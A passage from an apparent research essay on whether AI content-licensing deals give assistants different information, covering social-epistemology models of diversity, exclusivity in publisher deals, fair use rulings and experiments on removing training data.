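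Shared mistakes may also be deliberate. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, warns that if everyone came to use models controlled by a handful of companies, those companies could filter what people learn and choose which of the models' biases to correct. Roper, who also worries about ownership, thinks AI companies have no interest in "speaking truth to power", whereas the average news organisation has at least some. Williams likens assistants to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago, in which experts would assemble facts and explain them to citizens and policymakers. Roper thinks the companies that now do this work are gatekeepers that have replaced the old media owners and are no more accountable to the public.

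## The view that some difference between assistants is useful

If a few companies will assemble the facts for everyone, the public may be safer when their assistants don't all give the same answers. Two assistants that make separate mistakes will rarely mislead all of Wexley at once. People who hold this view agree that a divided public is bad, but they want some disagreement to remain, which they think is valuable only if people can compare the answers. Most of their argument comes from social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how groups come to know things, and much of it predates AI assistants.

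### Mill and Kitcher

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave several reasons for letting people voice unpopular opinions. An unpopular opinion might be true. It might also be wrong overall but contain some truth that the accepted view leaves out, which Mill thought was more common. Even when the accepted view is entirely right, people who never have to defend it tend to forget the reasons for it and hold it as a prejudice.

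Mill's point about partial truths fits the two accounts of Hill Street School, one blaming the roof and the other the falling enrolment. But he thought people needed to hear both sides. He feared "the quiet suppression of half" of the truth more than open conflict, because errors harden when people attend to only one side. A town in which each half hears one account is close to what he warned against. He expected calmer bystanders to gain the most from an argument and committed partisans to gain little. He also thought that people should dispute fewer questions as knowledge improves. So his argument supports differences between assistants on questions that are still open, provided that people hear both sides.

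In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher gives a mathematical argument for dividing up research. He imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by X-ray crystallography or by guessing and building models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so every chemist uses X-rays. If model-building is the only method that would work, they never find the structure.

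Kitcher supposes that $n$ chemists using method $i$ succeed with probability $p_i(1 - e^{-kn})$. Here $p_i$ is the most the method could achieve with unlimited staff, and $k$ measures how quickly extra staff pay off. Each new chemist adds less than the one before. If $N$ chemists are available and at most one method can work, the community does best when the number using the better method is

$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}.$$

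With invented values of 20 chemists, $k = 0.2$, $p_1 = 0.6$ and $p_2 = 0.3$, the formula gives 11.7 chemists on X-rays. Rounding that to 12 and putting the other 8 on models gives a 79% chance of success, compared with 59% if all 20 use X-rays.

Ambition can produce a split like this without anyone planning it. If the discoverer wins a prize, a chemist may prefer the method with fewer people competing for the credit. AI companies have a similar reason to try what their rivals haven't. However, Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise the right answer once somebody finds it, and that the whole community then benefits. When assistant A gives the right answer about the school, assistant B's users don't receive it, and if they saw both answers they might not know which to believe.

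### Zollman's model of shared evidence

Kevin Zollman, also a philosopher, asked in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) how much scientists should hear about one another's results. He adapts a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Medical researchers choose between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each researcher starts by assigning some probability to the new one being better.

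In each round, every researcher uses the treatment she thinks is better. Only those who use the new treatment produce evidence about it. Each researcher then sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is linked to, and uses Bayes' rule to update her probability that the new treatment is better. The process ends when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better, or when everyone is using the old treatment, since there can then be no more evidence about the new one.

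Zollman gives an example in which four researchers start with probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, and the new treatment really is better. The two optimists try it, and both get mildly disappointing results, of a kind that has probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. If everyone shares results, the most optimistic researcher's odds become

$$\frac{0.66}{0.34} \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2 \approx 0.86,$$

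which is a probability of 0.46. Nobody now favours the new treatment, so nobody tests it again, and the group has lost it for good. Had she seen only her own result, her probability would have been 0.56 and she would have run another trial. The chance of two such disappointing results is 16%, so this isn't a freak outcome.

Zollman then ran computer simulations on networks of different shapes, 10,000 times each. In a "cycle", each researcher hears from two neighbours, and in a "complete" network everyone hears from everyone. The cycle settled on the better treatment more often, but the complete network got there much faster. He also tested every possible network of three to six researchers and found that those with fewer links were generally slower but more reliable. In a sparse network, a run of unlucky results reaches fewer researchers, so others keep testing.

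Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings and found that sparse links helped noticeably only when the group was small, each batch of data was small and the treatments were nearly equal. Zollman had given the old treatment a success rate of 50% and the new one 50.1%. In groups of ten, with 1,000 trials per researcher in each round, the cycle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's success rates, groups linked in a cycle found the better treatment in 100% of runs and those in a complete network in 99.12%, but the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average and the complete network 20.

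Zollman now accepts that diversity matters little on easy problems. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of the field, Zollman (2025) reports that experiments with people broadly agree with the models that limiting what members of a group see of one another's work can sometimes help the group find a better solution to a hard problem. Zollman also warns that preserving diversity delays consensus, and that some ways of preserving it tend to polarise a community.

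These results give no reason to want assistants to differ about whether the school board voted. Anyone who can see the record can easily answer that question, and hiding the record from half the town only delays the answer. Whether closing the school was wise is a harder question, and agreeing on an answer too soon could do some damage. But the comparison with Zollman's researchers is loose. His result depends on people giving up experiments once they lose faith in a treatment, and most people who ask an assistant about the news weren't gathering evidence to begin with.

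### Variety and isolation

Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better ways to stop a group from reaching a conclusion too early than keeping results from its members. Some researchers could stubbornly keep testing both treatments, or the group could demand more data before deciding, and everyone would still see all the evidence.

Two assistants can add variety by weighing the same documents differently, and someone who compares their answers learns which conclusions depend on judgement. If each assistant instead holds documents that the other cannot see, this isolation adds variety only if someone brings the documents together.

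Suppose that assistant A has the *Courier*'s report on the neglected roof, and assistant B has a state document, licensed only to B's maker, offering repair grants to any school with more than 150 pupils. Hill Street has 190. Neither assistant can tell a parent that the state might pay for the roof. A parent who compared the two documents could work this out and might take it to the board.

Comparing the assistants' conclusions is less useful without their evidence. Suppose a parent initially sees a 50% chance the board will reverse its decision. Assistant A has a document that is three times as likely to exist if a reversal is coming, so it puts the chance at 75%. Assistant B also says 75%. If B has a separate document of equal strength, and the two are independent, the combined odds are $3 \times 3 = 9$ to 1, or 90%. If B is relying on the same document as A, the right figure is still 75%.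 The parent sees the same two answers in both cases, so she needs to know what the assistants read.

Zollman's models don't support isolation either. He recommends limiting information only "without making the network disconnected". In four of the five most reliable six-person networks, removing any one link would have split the network in two, but with every link in place, a discovery could eventually reach everyone.

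An experiment on language models comes closer to the case of exclusive data. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, studied what happens when models learn from text that models wrote, which tends to make them worse over time. They divided a fixed body of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After each round, they pooled and shuffled everything the copies had written, then divided it among them as training data for the next round. They measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text. A single model with all the text did best at first, but over ten rounds the group of four had the best average score. With larger models, the best number of copies rose to 16.

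This is some evidence that dividing data among models can help in the long run. But these models were tiny, and in the main experiment they were given no new human writing after the start. When Hodel and West replaced a tenth of the generated text with original text in every round, the gaps between the groups narrowed. Each model also kept learning from what the others had written, much as real models learn from AI-written text on the web, so an exclusive archive would have a similar effect only to the extent that its contents reached other models through assistants' answers.

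Useful differences don't require rival AIs or exclusive data. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulated communities of 100 researchers, each making 20 yes-or-no decisions about how to tackle a problem. When a researcher consulted the shared AI, it recommended the most successful colleague's choices on ten of those decisions. This reduced the variety of approaches by 25% on average, and it reliably improved results only when the problem split neatly into separate parts and researchers used the AI in moderation. A personalised AI, which suggested the single change that would most help the researcher asking, helped with a much wider range of problems. This tool was idealised, since it always identified the best change, but the gain came from fitting advice to each person's situation.

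### The case for national and minority-language models

The large assistants may all lack the same knowledge, in which case comparing them won't reveal the gap. *Culture in the Code* (2026) argues that English dominates training data and that a single way of knowing is crowding out other traditions. Abiri and Towfigh add that laws protecting a range of viewpoints are based on the assumption that diverse knowledge already exists and needs only a channel to the public. If people increasingly form their views with the help of similarly trained models, that diversity may shrink, and more channels won't restore it.

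A model built for one country or language could supply some of what the large companies' models lack if its developers trained it on local newspapers, court records and radio transcripts that those companies never collected. Hodel and West suggest subsidising AI systems that use less common data and serve minority communities, and compare this with American policy to preserve minority-owned banks.

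Such a model can add to what the public as a whole can find out, whereas the *Courier*'s exclusive licence reduces what assistant B's users can learn. But the benefit depends on who can use the new material. If the national model's owner keeps the archive private, its users become one more separate audience. If the owner licenses the archive to everyone, the large assistants can learn from it too, and people can get much of the missing knowledge without switching. A separate model would then be useful mainly for its different judgement about what is important. A government that pays for a model may want to influence that judgement, so the case for national models also depends on how they behave in practice.

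### Whether anyone will compare

The obvious objection is that most people won't consult a second assistant. Hardly anyone in the Pew study clicked a link inside an AI summary, and asking another assistant the same question takes more effort. If people don't compare answers, differences between assistants bring the harms of division without any of the benefits that Mill and Zollman describe.

Supporters can answer that a few people might do the comparing for everyone else. One parent who asks both assistants about Hill Street School can tell the others at the gate, and a journalist can tell the whole town. Suppose, inventing the numbers, that 5% of residents check a second assistant on a given question and that everyone discusses it with 20 others chosen at random. The chance of talking to at least one person who checked is

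$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

If only 0.5% check, the chance falls to about 10%. The answer therefore works much better for a controversy everyone in town is discussing than for a small fact nobody thinks to question. It also depends on people passing on the discrepancies they find. Zollman's 2025 review describes a model in which corrections spread less widely than the original falsehood, because only people who had already accepted the falsehood take up and share the correction.

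People could compare assistants' answers more easily if assistants showed which sources they had used and which they couldn't reach, or if software sent the same question to several assistants. Without tools like these, I expect isolation to be more common than useful variety, at least on local matters.

### Where the three views disagree

The three views make different assumptions about whether data deals exclude rivals in practice. If publishers mostly sell to several companies, there is little exclusive material to divide the public or provide useful variety.

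People who fear division think different data will often lead assistants to different answers, while those who expect convergence think it mostly won't. People who welcome some difference would like assistants to vary in judgement but agree on basic facts. Exclusive data could easily produce assistants that make similar judgements but disagree on basic facts.

People who fear that differences between assistants will divide the public assume that each assistant's users form a separate audience, while those who hope the variety will be useful assume that enough users of different assistants stay in contact.

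Differences between assistants may also help people oversee AI systems. One way to catch a model's errors is a consistency check, which puts the same question to several models and treats disagreement as a warning. Another is debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a less knowledgeable judge. Models with different information may be less likely to share a mistake, and one model's answer may expose a mistake in another's. But they may also disagree merely because one of them lacks a document, and a judge who cannot see that document will struggle to tell which model is right.

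## Do licensing deals shut rival assistants out?

As far as outsiders can tell, licensing contracts rarely stop a publisher from selling to a second AI company, and most of the publishers with the best-known archives have sold to several. Rivals more often lose access because one company owns the material, or because a publisher licenses its material to one company and blocks or sues the others.

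### The deals on record

Rob Kelly counted 91 public licensing deals in June 2026 and 99 in September. In his June count, in Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), OpenAI had 24 deals, almost twice as many as Microsoft or Meta, and Anthropic had none. Of the 91 deals, 48 were with news publishers, 16 were for music and audio, and 12 were for images and video.

Buyers increasingly want current material. Kelly counted two deals for live access or attribution in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and projected 34 for 2026. Most deals announced in 2024 included training, but he now sees training as the emphasis in only 40–50%, according to The Media Copilot. This shift makes exclusivity more important for recent news. A company without a licence for an old archive may have copied much of it from the open web years ago, but it can't have copied news that hasn't been published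 yet. But a retrieval licence gives its buyer nothing once it lapses, so any advantage it creates is easier to reverse than one gained through training.

The public deals may be a small part of the market. JC Cangilla, who used to negotiate content deals for Meta, guessed in conversation with Kelly that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one, which would mean between 4,550 and 9,100 private deals in June. Even if the ratio were only two to one, most deals would be private. Public deals are also a biased sample. Kelly thinks OpenAI announces its deals partly to show publishers that it is a willing customer, and a company that had bought exclusive rights might prefer not to announce it.

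### Exclusive contracts

News Corp's agreement with OpenAI, worth $250 million over five years by Kelly's account, is among the largest. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) describes access to current and archived articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, the London *Times*, the *Australian* and other titles. OpenAI may display this material in answers and use it to "enhance its products". The announcement doesn't mention exclusivity, and the contract didn't stop News Corp from signing a three-year deal with Meta in 2026 for up to $50 million a year.

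CNN's agreement with Google, announced in October 2026, also looks non-exclusive. The companies disclosed no terms, and it is unclear which Google products will use CNN's journalism. CNN had already licensed its reporting to Meta, and it said in its press release that it was still in discussions with "responsible industry players" (quoted in *CNN signs AI partnership with Google to license its content*, Sicurella, 2026). CNN would have little reason for those talks if Google had bought sole rights to all uses of its journalism, though Google could still have sole rights to a particular use.

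The Associated Press (AP) licensed its archive to OpenAI in 2023, agreed to supply a live feed for Google's Gemini in 2025, and has reportedly supplied Claude with polling data for election night on 3 November. Neither the AP nor Anthropic has published a statement about their deal. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) relays a report in the trade magazine Adweek that relied on two unnamed people. Anthropic didn't reply when asked about the deal, and the AP said nothing on the record. Adweek didn't report that it included race calls, results or the AP's archive. The three companies may therefore be buying quite different things from the AP, so a count of buyers can overstate how much their assistants have in common.

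A contract without an exclusivity clause can also shut out rivals. In the US government's case against Google over its search monopoly, OpenAI executive Nick Turley testified about Google's "most favoured nation" terms, which require a publisher to give Google any better deal it gives another buyer. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) cited his testimony to argue that these terms, together with Google's ability to pay "a lot more money", had effectively shut OpenAI out of many agreements.

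An invented example shows how such a clause could do this. Suppose one AI company pays the *Wexley Courier* $100,000 a year under a most-favoured-nation clause that covers price, and a smaller company offers $40,000 for the same rights. Without the clause, the *Courier* would accept and earn $140,000. With it, the first company's price would also fall to $40,000, so the *Courier* would earn only $80,000 and should refuse. More generally, if $n$ companies each pay $P$ under such clauses, a new buyer must offer a price $p$ such that

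$$(n+1)p > nP, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{n}{n+1}P.$$

The threshold is $50,000 with one existing buyer and $80,000 with four. Each extra sale on these terms makes it harder for a poorer company to get a license.

Publishers may be able to avoid the problem by selling the newcomer a different package of rights. Google disputed the government's account. OpenAI now has more public deals than any other company, so it can hardly be shut out of the whole market. The clauses are probably a bigger problem for much smaller companies.

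### Exclusivity through ownership

A publisher with no assistant of its own has good reason to sell to every company that will pay. A company that owns both the material and an assistant may prefer to give up the fees and keep the material from competitors. X and YouTube both belong to companies like this.

 xAI bought X in March 2025, and three months later X changed its developer terms to forbid anyone from using its posts to train large AI models. YouTube's terms forbid automated downloading without permission. Google's purchase of Spirit Airlines' internal records also belongs here.

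These terms restrict access only as far as owners enforce them. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4. Public posts and videos also reach rival assistants indirectly, because journalists quote them. An owner's lasting advantage is probably volume and speed, such as the ability to search everyone's posts in the first hour after an event.

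### Exclusivity by default

The *New York Times* has one AI licensing agreement, with Amazon, according to Tobitt (2026) in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*. It lets Amazon show summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa and train its models on the newspaper's content. The *Times* sued OpenAI in 2023 and Perplexity, an AI search company, in 2025. Even if Amazon's contract is non-exclusive, Amazon could still be the only assistant maker with a licence. However, Kelly's list also includes a $100 million arrangement between the *Times* and Google, which Tobitt evidently doesn't count as an AI licence.

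This kind of exclusivity can end quickly. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper *Folha* announced a deal with Google and shortly afterwards settled its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement. Kelly expects the *Times* to settle with OpenAI too.

AI companies' choice of publishers can have a similar effect. Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive, told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, that OpenAI appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. Google signs a handful more. If OpenAI licensed a country's largest newspaper and a competitor licensed only the second largest, their assistants could draw on different reporting even if neither contract were exclusive. In practice, the largest publishers often license their work to more than one AI company. *Le Monde*, for instance,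 has deals with both OpenAI and Meta.

Default exclusivity is stronger when publishers block crawlers. Publishers kept blocking Anthropic's crawler while the company had no licences, according to Ehsan. The Justice Department argued that publishers dislike admitting several search engines' crawlers but often admit Google's because they depend on its traffic. Google's Google-Extended setting lets publishers refuse to have their pages used to train its foundation models. But it doesn't let them refuse the use of their pages to fine-tune search models or in AI Overviews, according to PPC Land's *Google emphasizes AI competition after court rejects Chrome breakup demands*. Google can therefore get material for its search summaries that its rivals cannot, without paying for a licence.

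Small publishers are "effectively absent" from the licensing market, according to Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026). In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, calls deals like News Corp's outliers. But Google's pilot programme with 400 publications includes regional outlets such as the *Texas Tribune*.

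A small paper can give one company an advantage without signing a deal. If the *Courier* blocks every crawler except Google's because it needs readers from search, Google's summaries may be the only AI answers that draw on its report. A small paper seems more likely to do this than to sign an exclusive contract.

### Resale to several companies

The best evidence against the fear that deals will divide assistants is that data owners often sell to several AI companies. By June 2026, Media and the Machine had counted seven public deals for the image library Shutterstock, six for Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, and five for Reddit. According to Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, Condé Nast has now signed with Meta after already licensing its content to OpenAI. Its former chief executive disclosed the agreement at an internal meeting, which shows that even a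 major deal can easily stay out of public view.

| Publisher | Some reported AI licensees | Some AI companies it has sued |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | Amazon | OpenAI, Perplexity |
| News Corp | OpenAI, Meta | Perplexity |
| CNN | Meta, Google | Perplexity |
| Associated Press | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | None reported here |
| *Folha* | OpenAI, Google | OpenAI (settled) |

Exclusivity is expensive because a publisher can sell the same text again at almost no cost. News Corp gets about $50 million a year from OpenAI and up to the same from Meta. A company that wanted exclusive rights to News Corp's articles would have to match both payments, plus whatever Google, Amazon and others might offer. Kelly reads OpenAI's many deals as a sign that it sees access to proprietary content as a "strategic moat". But the deals give OpenAI little protection if its competitors can buy the same articles.

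Exclusive rights should be much cheaper when few companies want the material. The *Courier* might accept a modest payment for exclusivity if no other offers were likely. The cost that deters exclusive contracts for national news may therefore do little to deter them for local news.

### What fair use changes

American copyright law permits some copying without permission as "fair use". If training qualifies, a company doesn't need a licence to train on a text it has lawfully obtained, so a rival's training licence cannot stop it from using that text for training.

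The early rulings differ on whether training on copyrighted work without permission is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge in California held that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims. Two days after that ruling, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown enough evidence of harm to their books' market, though he thought that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases. Earlier that year, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a court had rejected fair use for a company that used material from the legal database Westlaw to build a competing research tool.

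In August 2026, the Association of American Publishers (2026) and two other trade groups asked for permission to file a brief against the defendants in a California case over the Mosaic language models. A hearing was set for 30 October. The *New York Times*' case against OpenAI had not reached trial by mid-October.

Even a broad fair use victory for AI companies would leave some exclusivity in place. The right to train on a document is of little use to a company that cannot get a copy, so fair use would not give Google's competitors access to Spirit's emails. The 2025 rulings also concerned training, while the market is moving towards retrieval. A court could allow training on old articles but reject a service that fetches this morning's article and gives readers a substitute for it.

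Anthropic's behaviour fits this distinction. Media executives said in August 2026 that the company believed fair use covered its use of publishers' content and that it had no plans for licensing deals. Three months later it was paying the AP for up-to-date polling data, which a legal right to train on old articles would not have given it on election night.

If courts required licences for training, exclusion could get worse. The largest companies could pay hundreds of publishers, while a university or a start-up might be able to afford licences from only a few.

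### Collective and statutory licences

Under a collective licence, an AI company pays one organisation for access to many publishers' work. Yahoo took the first licence from the Internet Licensing Collective, formerly the RSL Collective, in November 2026 for its AI search engine, Scout. Sara Guaglione (2026) reported in the trade publication Digiday that publishers of all sizes can take part and that the fee is tied to revenue. Such a fee should help newcomers, because a small company wouldn't have to match what Google can pay, as it might under a most-favoured-nation clause.

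The collective had about 1,500 media members, including the *Guardian*, the AP, Reddit and Wikipedia, when the Reuters Institute described its plans. If every assistant maker took the collective's licence, they would all have access to much the same material. So far, Yahoo is the only announced licensee. Members can withdraw particular content or opt out of licences with particular companies, so a publisher could join the collective and still reserve its most valuable work for one buyer.

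Denmark shows another way collective bargaining can prevent unequal access between assistants. Almost the entire Danish news industry negotiates through one organisation, and no Danish outlet has a deal with OpenAI. The organisation sued OpenAI in 2026 for allegedly training on Danish journalism without permission. While the publishers refuse deals together, OpenAI cannot gain an advantage by signing the largest newspaper alone. But if they also refuse every other assistant maker, all assistants may be worse informed about Denmark. Some difference in access remains, because the Danish publishers have licensed a separate chatbot, built with the company ProRata.

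A statutory licence would go further, because the law would grant access and a regulator would set the price. A study for the European Parliament recommends this as the main framework, partly because voluntary deals produce selective coverage and incomplete datasets. Brookings prefers a version that lets publishers opt out and make their own deals. That respects publishers' choices, but it would again allow exclusive deals for those with the most to sell. A UK House of Lords committee instead recommends that the government rule out copyright exceptions for training and strengthen licensing, transparency and enforcement. This could give publishers more control and better payment, but it would also let a publisher license its work to one AI company and refuse the rest.

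### The Google search judgment

The US government sought a ban on exclusive data deals, but only for Google. After a court found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, the Justice Department proposed barring it from licensing publishers' data exclusively, or on terms that restricted them from licensing the same data to other search engines and AI developers. It also proposed giving publishers more power to keep their content out of Google's AI products.

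The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) imposed neither remedy. Its limits on Google's contracts cover how Google distributes its products. For example, Google may not pay a phone maker on condition that it not carry a rival's AI product, and agreements that make Google's search engine or assistant the default must end after a year. In the court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the judge explained that a remedy needed a factual basis and that he had rejected proposals without enough evidence. In *Court Remedies Ruling in Google Antitrust Case*, the News/Media Alliance complained that publishers had received no remedy for Google's use of their content in AI products.

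The judgment requires Google to share some data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. For each page in its search index, Google must provide the address, the dates when it first saw and last crawled the page, a spam score and a few other labels. It doesn't have to provide the text, and the judgment isn't intended to transfer publishers' intellectual property. Competitors can also buy Google's search results for up to 40% of their annual American queries in the first year, and for a smaller share after that. Assistant B's maker might therefore discover that the *Courier* had published a story about Hill Street School, but it would still need the *Courier*'s permission to crawl the site or license the article.

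### Disclosures that would settle the question

The most useful terms to disclose for each deal would be whether the publisher may sell the same rights to others, whether any buyer has a most-favoured-nation clause, whether the licence covers training or retrieval, and when it ends. Companies could publish all of this without revealing the price. Brookings wants disclosure of deal terms and data use to be mandatory, mainly so that publishers can bargain with better information, but the same rules would also show whether rivals can buy the material.

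A regulator could learn a good deal by reading a sample of contracts in confidence. If 5% of all deals were exclusive, a random sample of 59 would contain at least one exclusive deal about 95% of the time, since

$$1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 0.95.$$

If a regulator sampled licensing deals and found no exclusive ones, that would be fairly strong evidence that exclusive contracts are rare. The regulator would need to sample private deals as well as announced ones, and to look separately at local news, where a single exclusive contract could cover a town's only newspaper.

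Contracts would not show when an assistant has sole access to a source because its developer owns it or because no competitor happens to have access. To identify these cases, researchers would need AI companies to disclose which sources they own and use but withhold from competitors, and which websites their retrieval systems cannot read. Researchers can already inspect many websites' crawler instructions, but these don't show private feeds or whether companies obey the instructions. Comparing the assistants' actual access to each outlet would show how often one assistant can use a report that the others cannot.

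## Does different data lead to different answers?

Removing a publisher's text from a model's training data seems to change the model's answers very little, at least on subjects that many other people write about. Differences in retrieval are easier to find, and two assistants may cite quite different newspapers for the same questions. But researchers have measured assistants' sources much more carefully than their claims, so they still largely have to infer how often a data licence changes what an assistant tells people.

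### Training without sites that refuse crawlers

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained three small language models from scratch on different versions of one collection of educational web pages. The first version was the full collection. For the second, they removed sites that did not allow AI companies' crawlers as of January 2025, which cut 8% of the text. For the third, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, which cut about another 4%. Each model had 1.5 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

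The three models' average scores on ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU, a large set of exam questions, were then compared. The model trained on everything averaged 42.5%, the one without the sites that refuse crawlers 42.8%, and the one that also lacked the news publishers 42.6%, differences too small to mean anything. On one test, which mostly involves working out which of two nouns a sentence refers to, the models scored 52.2%, 57.5% and 55.2%, although the missing pages should not have made that task easier or harder.

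Fan and colleagues also used a set of factual questions sorted by type. They expected the loss of newspapers to make the model worse at questions about facts that change over time and about politicians' claims, but it didn't. The model trained without the blocked sites did do worse on facts that usually appear in tables and lists, and on false statements that people had written to fool language models.

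Copying explains much of this. Fan and colleagues searched the training text for 50-word runs from the *New York Times*. They found matches in 0.354% of documents in the full collection and in 0.267% after removing sites that blocked crawlers. About three-quarters of the matches remained, often because a blog that allowed crawlers had republished an article.

Medicine was the main exception. In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues took a model trained without the blocked sites and added some of them back during the last stage of training. In their longest run, of 1.7 trillion tokens, adding medical sites such as WebMD raised the score on health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%, and on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%. The gain on biomedical research did not appear in a shorter run. Adding news sites or mathematics and science sites made no consistent difference.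 But the medical sites supplied about 10 billion tokens and the news sites only about 1 billion, so medicine may have stood out partly because the model saw more medical text.

### Why broad tests miss single facts

A model could lose every fact that only one newspaper reported without its test scores visibly changing. Suppose that a test has 10,000 questions with four options each, and that ten of them depend on the newspaper. If a model goes from answering all ten correctly to guessing, it loses 7.5 correct answers on average, which lowers its score by 0.075 percentage points. The ordinary margin of chance on such a test, for a model that gets half the questions right, is about

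$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{10{,}000}} = 0.005,$$

or half a percentage point. The loss would be invisible. Nobody writes exam questions about Hill Street School in any case.

Fan and colleagues wrote a narrower test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about events in *New York Times* articles. The model trained on everything scored 28.9%, the one trained without blocked sites 27.5%, and the one trained without news publishers 27.3%. The scores fall in the expected order, but the differences could be due to chance because each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

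The larger problem is that guessing would score 25% on this test, so even the model trained on everything had learned very few of the facts, and removing some of its training data could not lower its score much. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 89.8% on the same questions without seeing the articles. It may have trained on the articles, learned the facts from other sites, or worked out the answers from general knowledge. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that larger models memorise more. Their results are good evidence that a model can learn general knowledge without data from the largest publishers, but weak evidence that a full-sized assistant would lose no specific facts without it.

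de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, used larger models, with 7 billion weights, and a much larger block of copyrighted text. The National Library of Norway, which led the project, has digitised almost every Norwegian book and about 85% of the country's newspapers. The team trained one model on 40 billion words without publishers' books and newspapers and another on 82 billion words that included them. The second collection also had more foreign text, to keep the languages in proportion. Both models trained for the same number of steps.

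Across 28 tasks, the model trained with the copyrighted text did 6.7% better on average. The team also gave the first model extra training on particular kinds of text. Newspapers improved its results by 6.4% and non-fiction books by 3.2%. Fiction made its results 1.4% worse but its writing more varied. The team didn't train a comparison model for longer on the original text, so some of these gains may come from the extra training itself.

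Most of the tasks tested language skills such as translation, summarising and grammar, so a better average doesn't mean the model knew many more facts. The team also continued training Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English, on each collection. The difference between those two versions was very small, and the one without the copyrighted text ranked first for world knowledge. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest either that more text brings diminishing returns or that Mistral had already learned from similar material.

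Today's assistants are much closer to the second case. A company that licenses an archive adds it to an enormous body of text, some of which probably reports the same events. The 6.7% gain therefore probably overstates how much one more archive would improve a leading assistant's general ability. The gain is weak evidence about how well the assistant would handle facts that appear only in that archive.

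### Removing chosen facts

A better way to study single facts is to remove some from the training data and ask about them afterwards. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, did this with 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died. They took a model trained on English and continued training it on Persian web text from which they had removed the facts in different ways. They then asked each resulting model to choose the right answer in Persian from five plausible options.

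| Persian training text | Text removed | Correct answers in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | None | 46.6% |
| Without random sentences that mention none of the subjects or answers | 7.8% | 47.2% |
| Without sentences that mention both a subject and its answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that mentions a subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |

The English model scored 26.0% before training on any Persian, so the complete Persian text added 20.6 points. Removing every sentence that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Einstein and Princeton, eliminated only 6.6 of those points, about a third. Oji and colleagues think the model inferred the facts from neighbouring sentences. Removing every mention of the facts' subjects eliminated 14.2 points, about two-thirds. The random removal shows that the missing facts caused these losses, not the smaller amount of text.

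These models were small, with 572 million weights, and could also draw on their English training. Even so, the experiment suggests that a model loses a fact mainly when nearly all the text about its subject is removed. Losing one newspaper's coverage of Einstein should have an effect similar to the random removal, because thousands of other pages mention him. But if the *Wexley Courier* withholds its coverage of Hill Street School, there may be almost no other text about the school for a model to learn from.

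English text wasn't much of a substitute on obscure subjects either. The general subjects in the study, such as Einstein, appeared a median of 196,000 times in the English text, whereas people and places from the Persian-speaking world appeared a median of 284 times. Oji and colleagues removed all mentions of the subjects from the Persian text. Of the questions it got right in English, the model still answered 41.5% of the general ones correctly but only 25.0% of the Persian-related ones, which is about what it would get if it couldn't read Persian.

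### Text that companies use without a licence

In all these experiments, the researchers controlled the training data. Outsiders who study commercial assistants usually don't know what the models were trained on, and they can't reliably infer it from a list of licences.

Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, tested whether OpenAI's models recognised paywalled text from books by O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher that had no licensing agreement with OpenAI. They showed each model a real paragraph and three paraphrases, in all 24 possible orders, and counted how often it picked the real one. A capable model can often spot human writing it hasn't read before. GPT-4o picked the real paragraph 78% of the time even in books published after its training data ended, so the researchers checked whether it did better still on books published before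 then.

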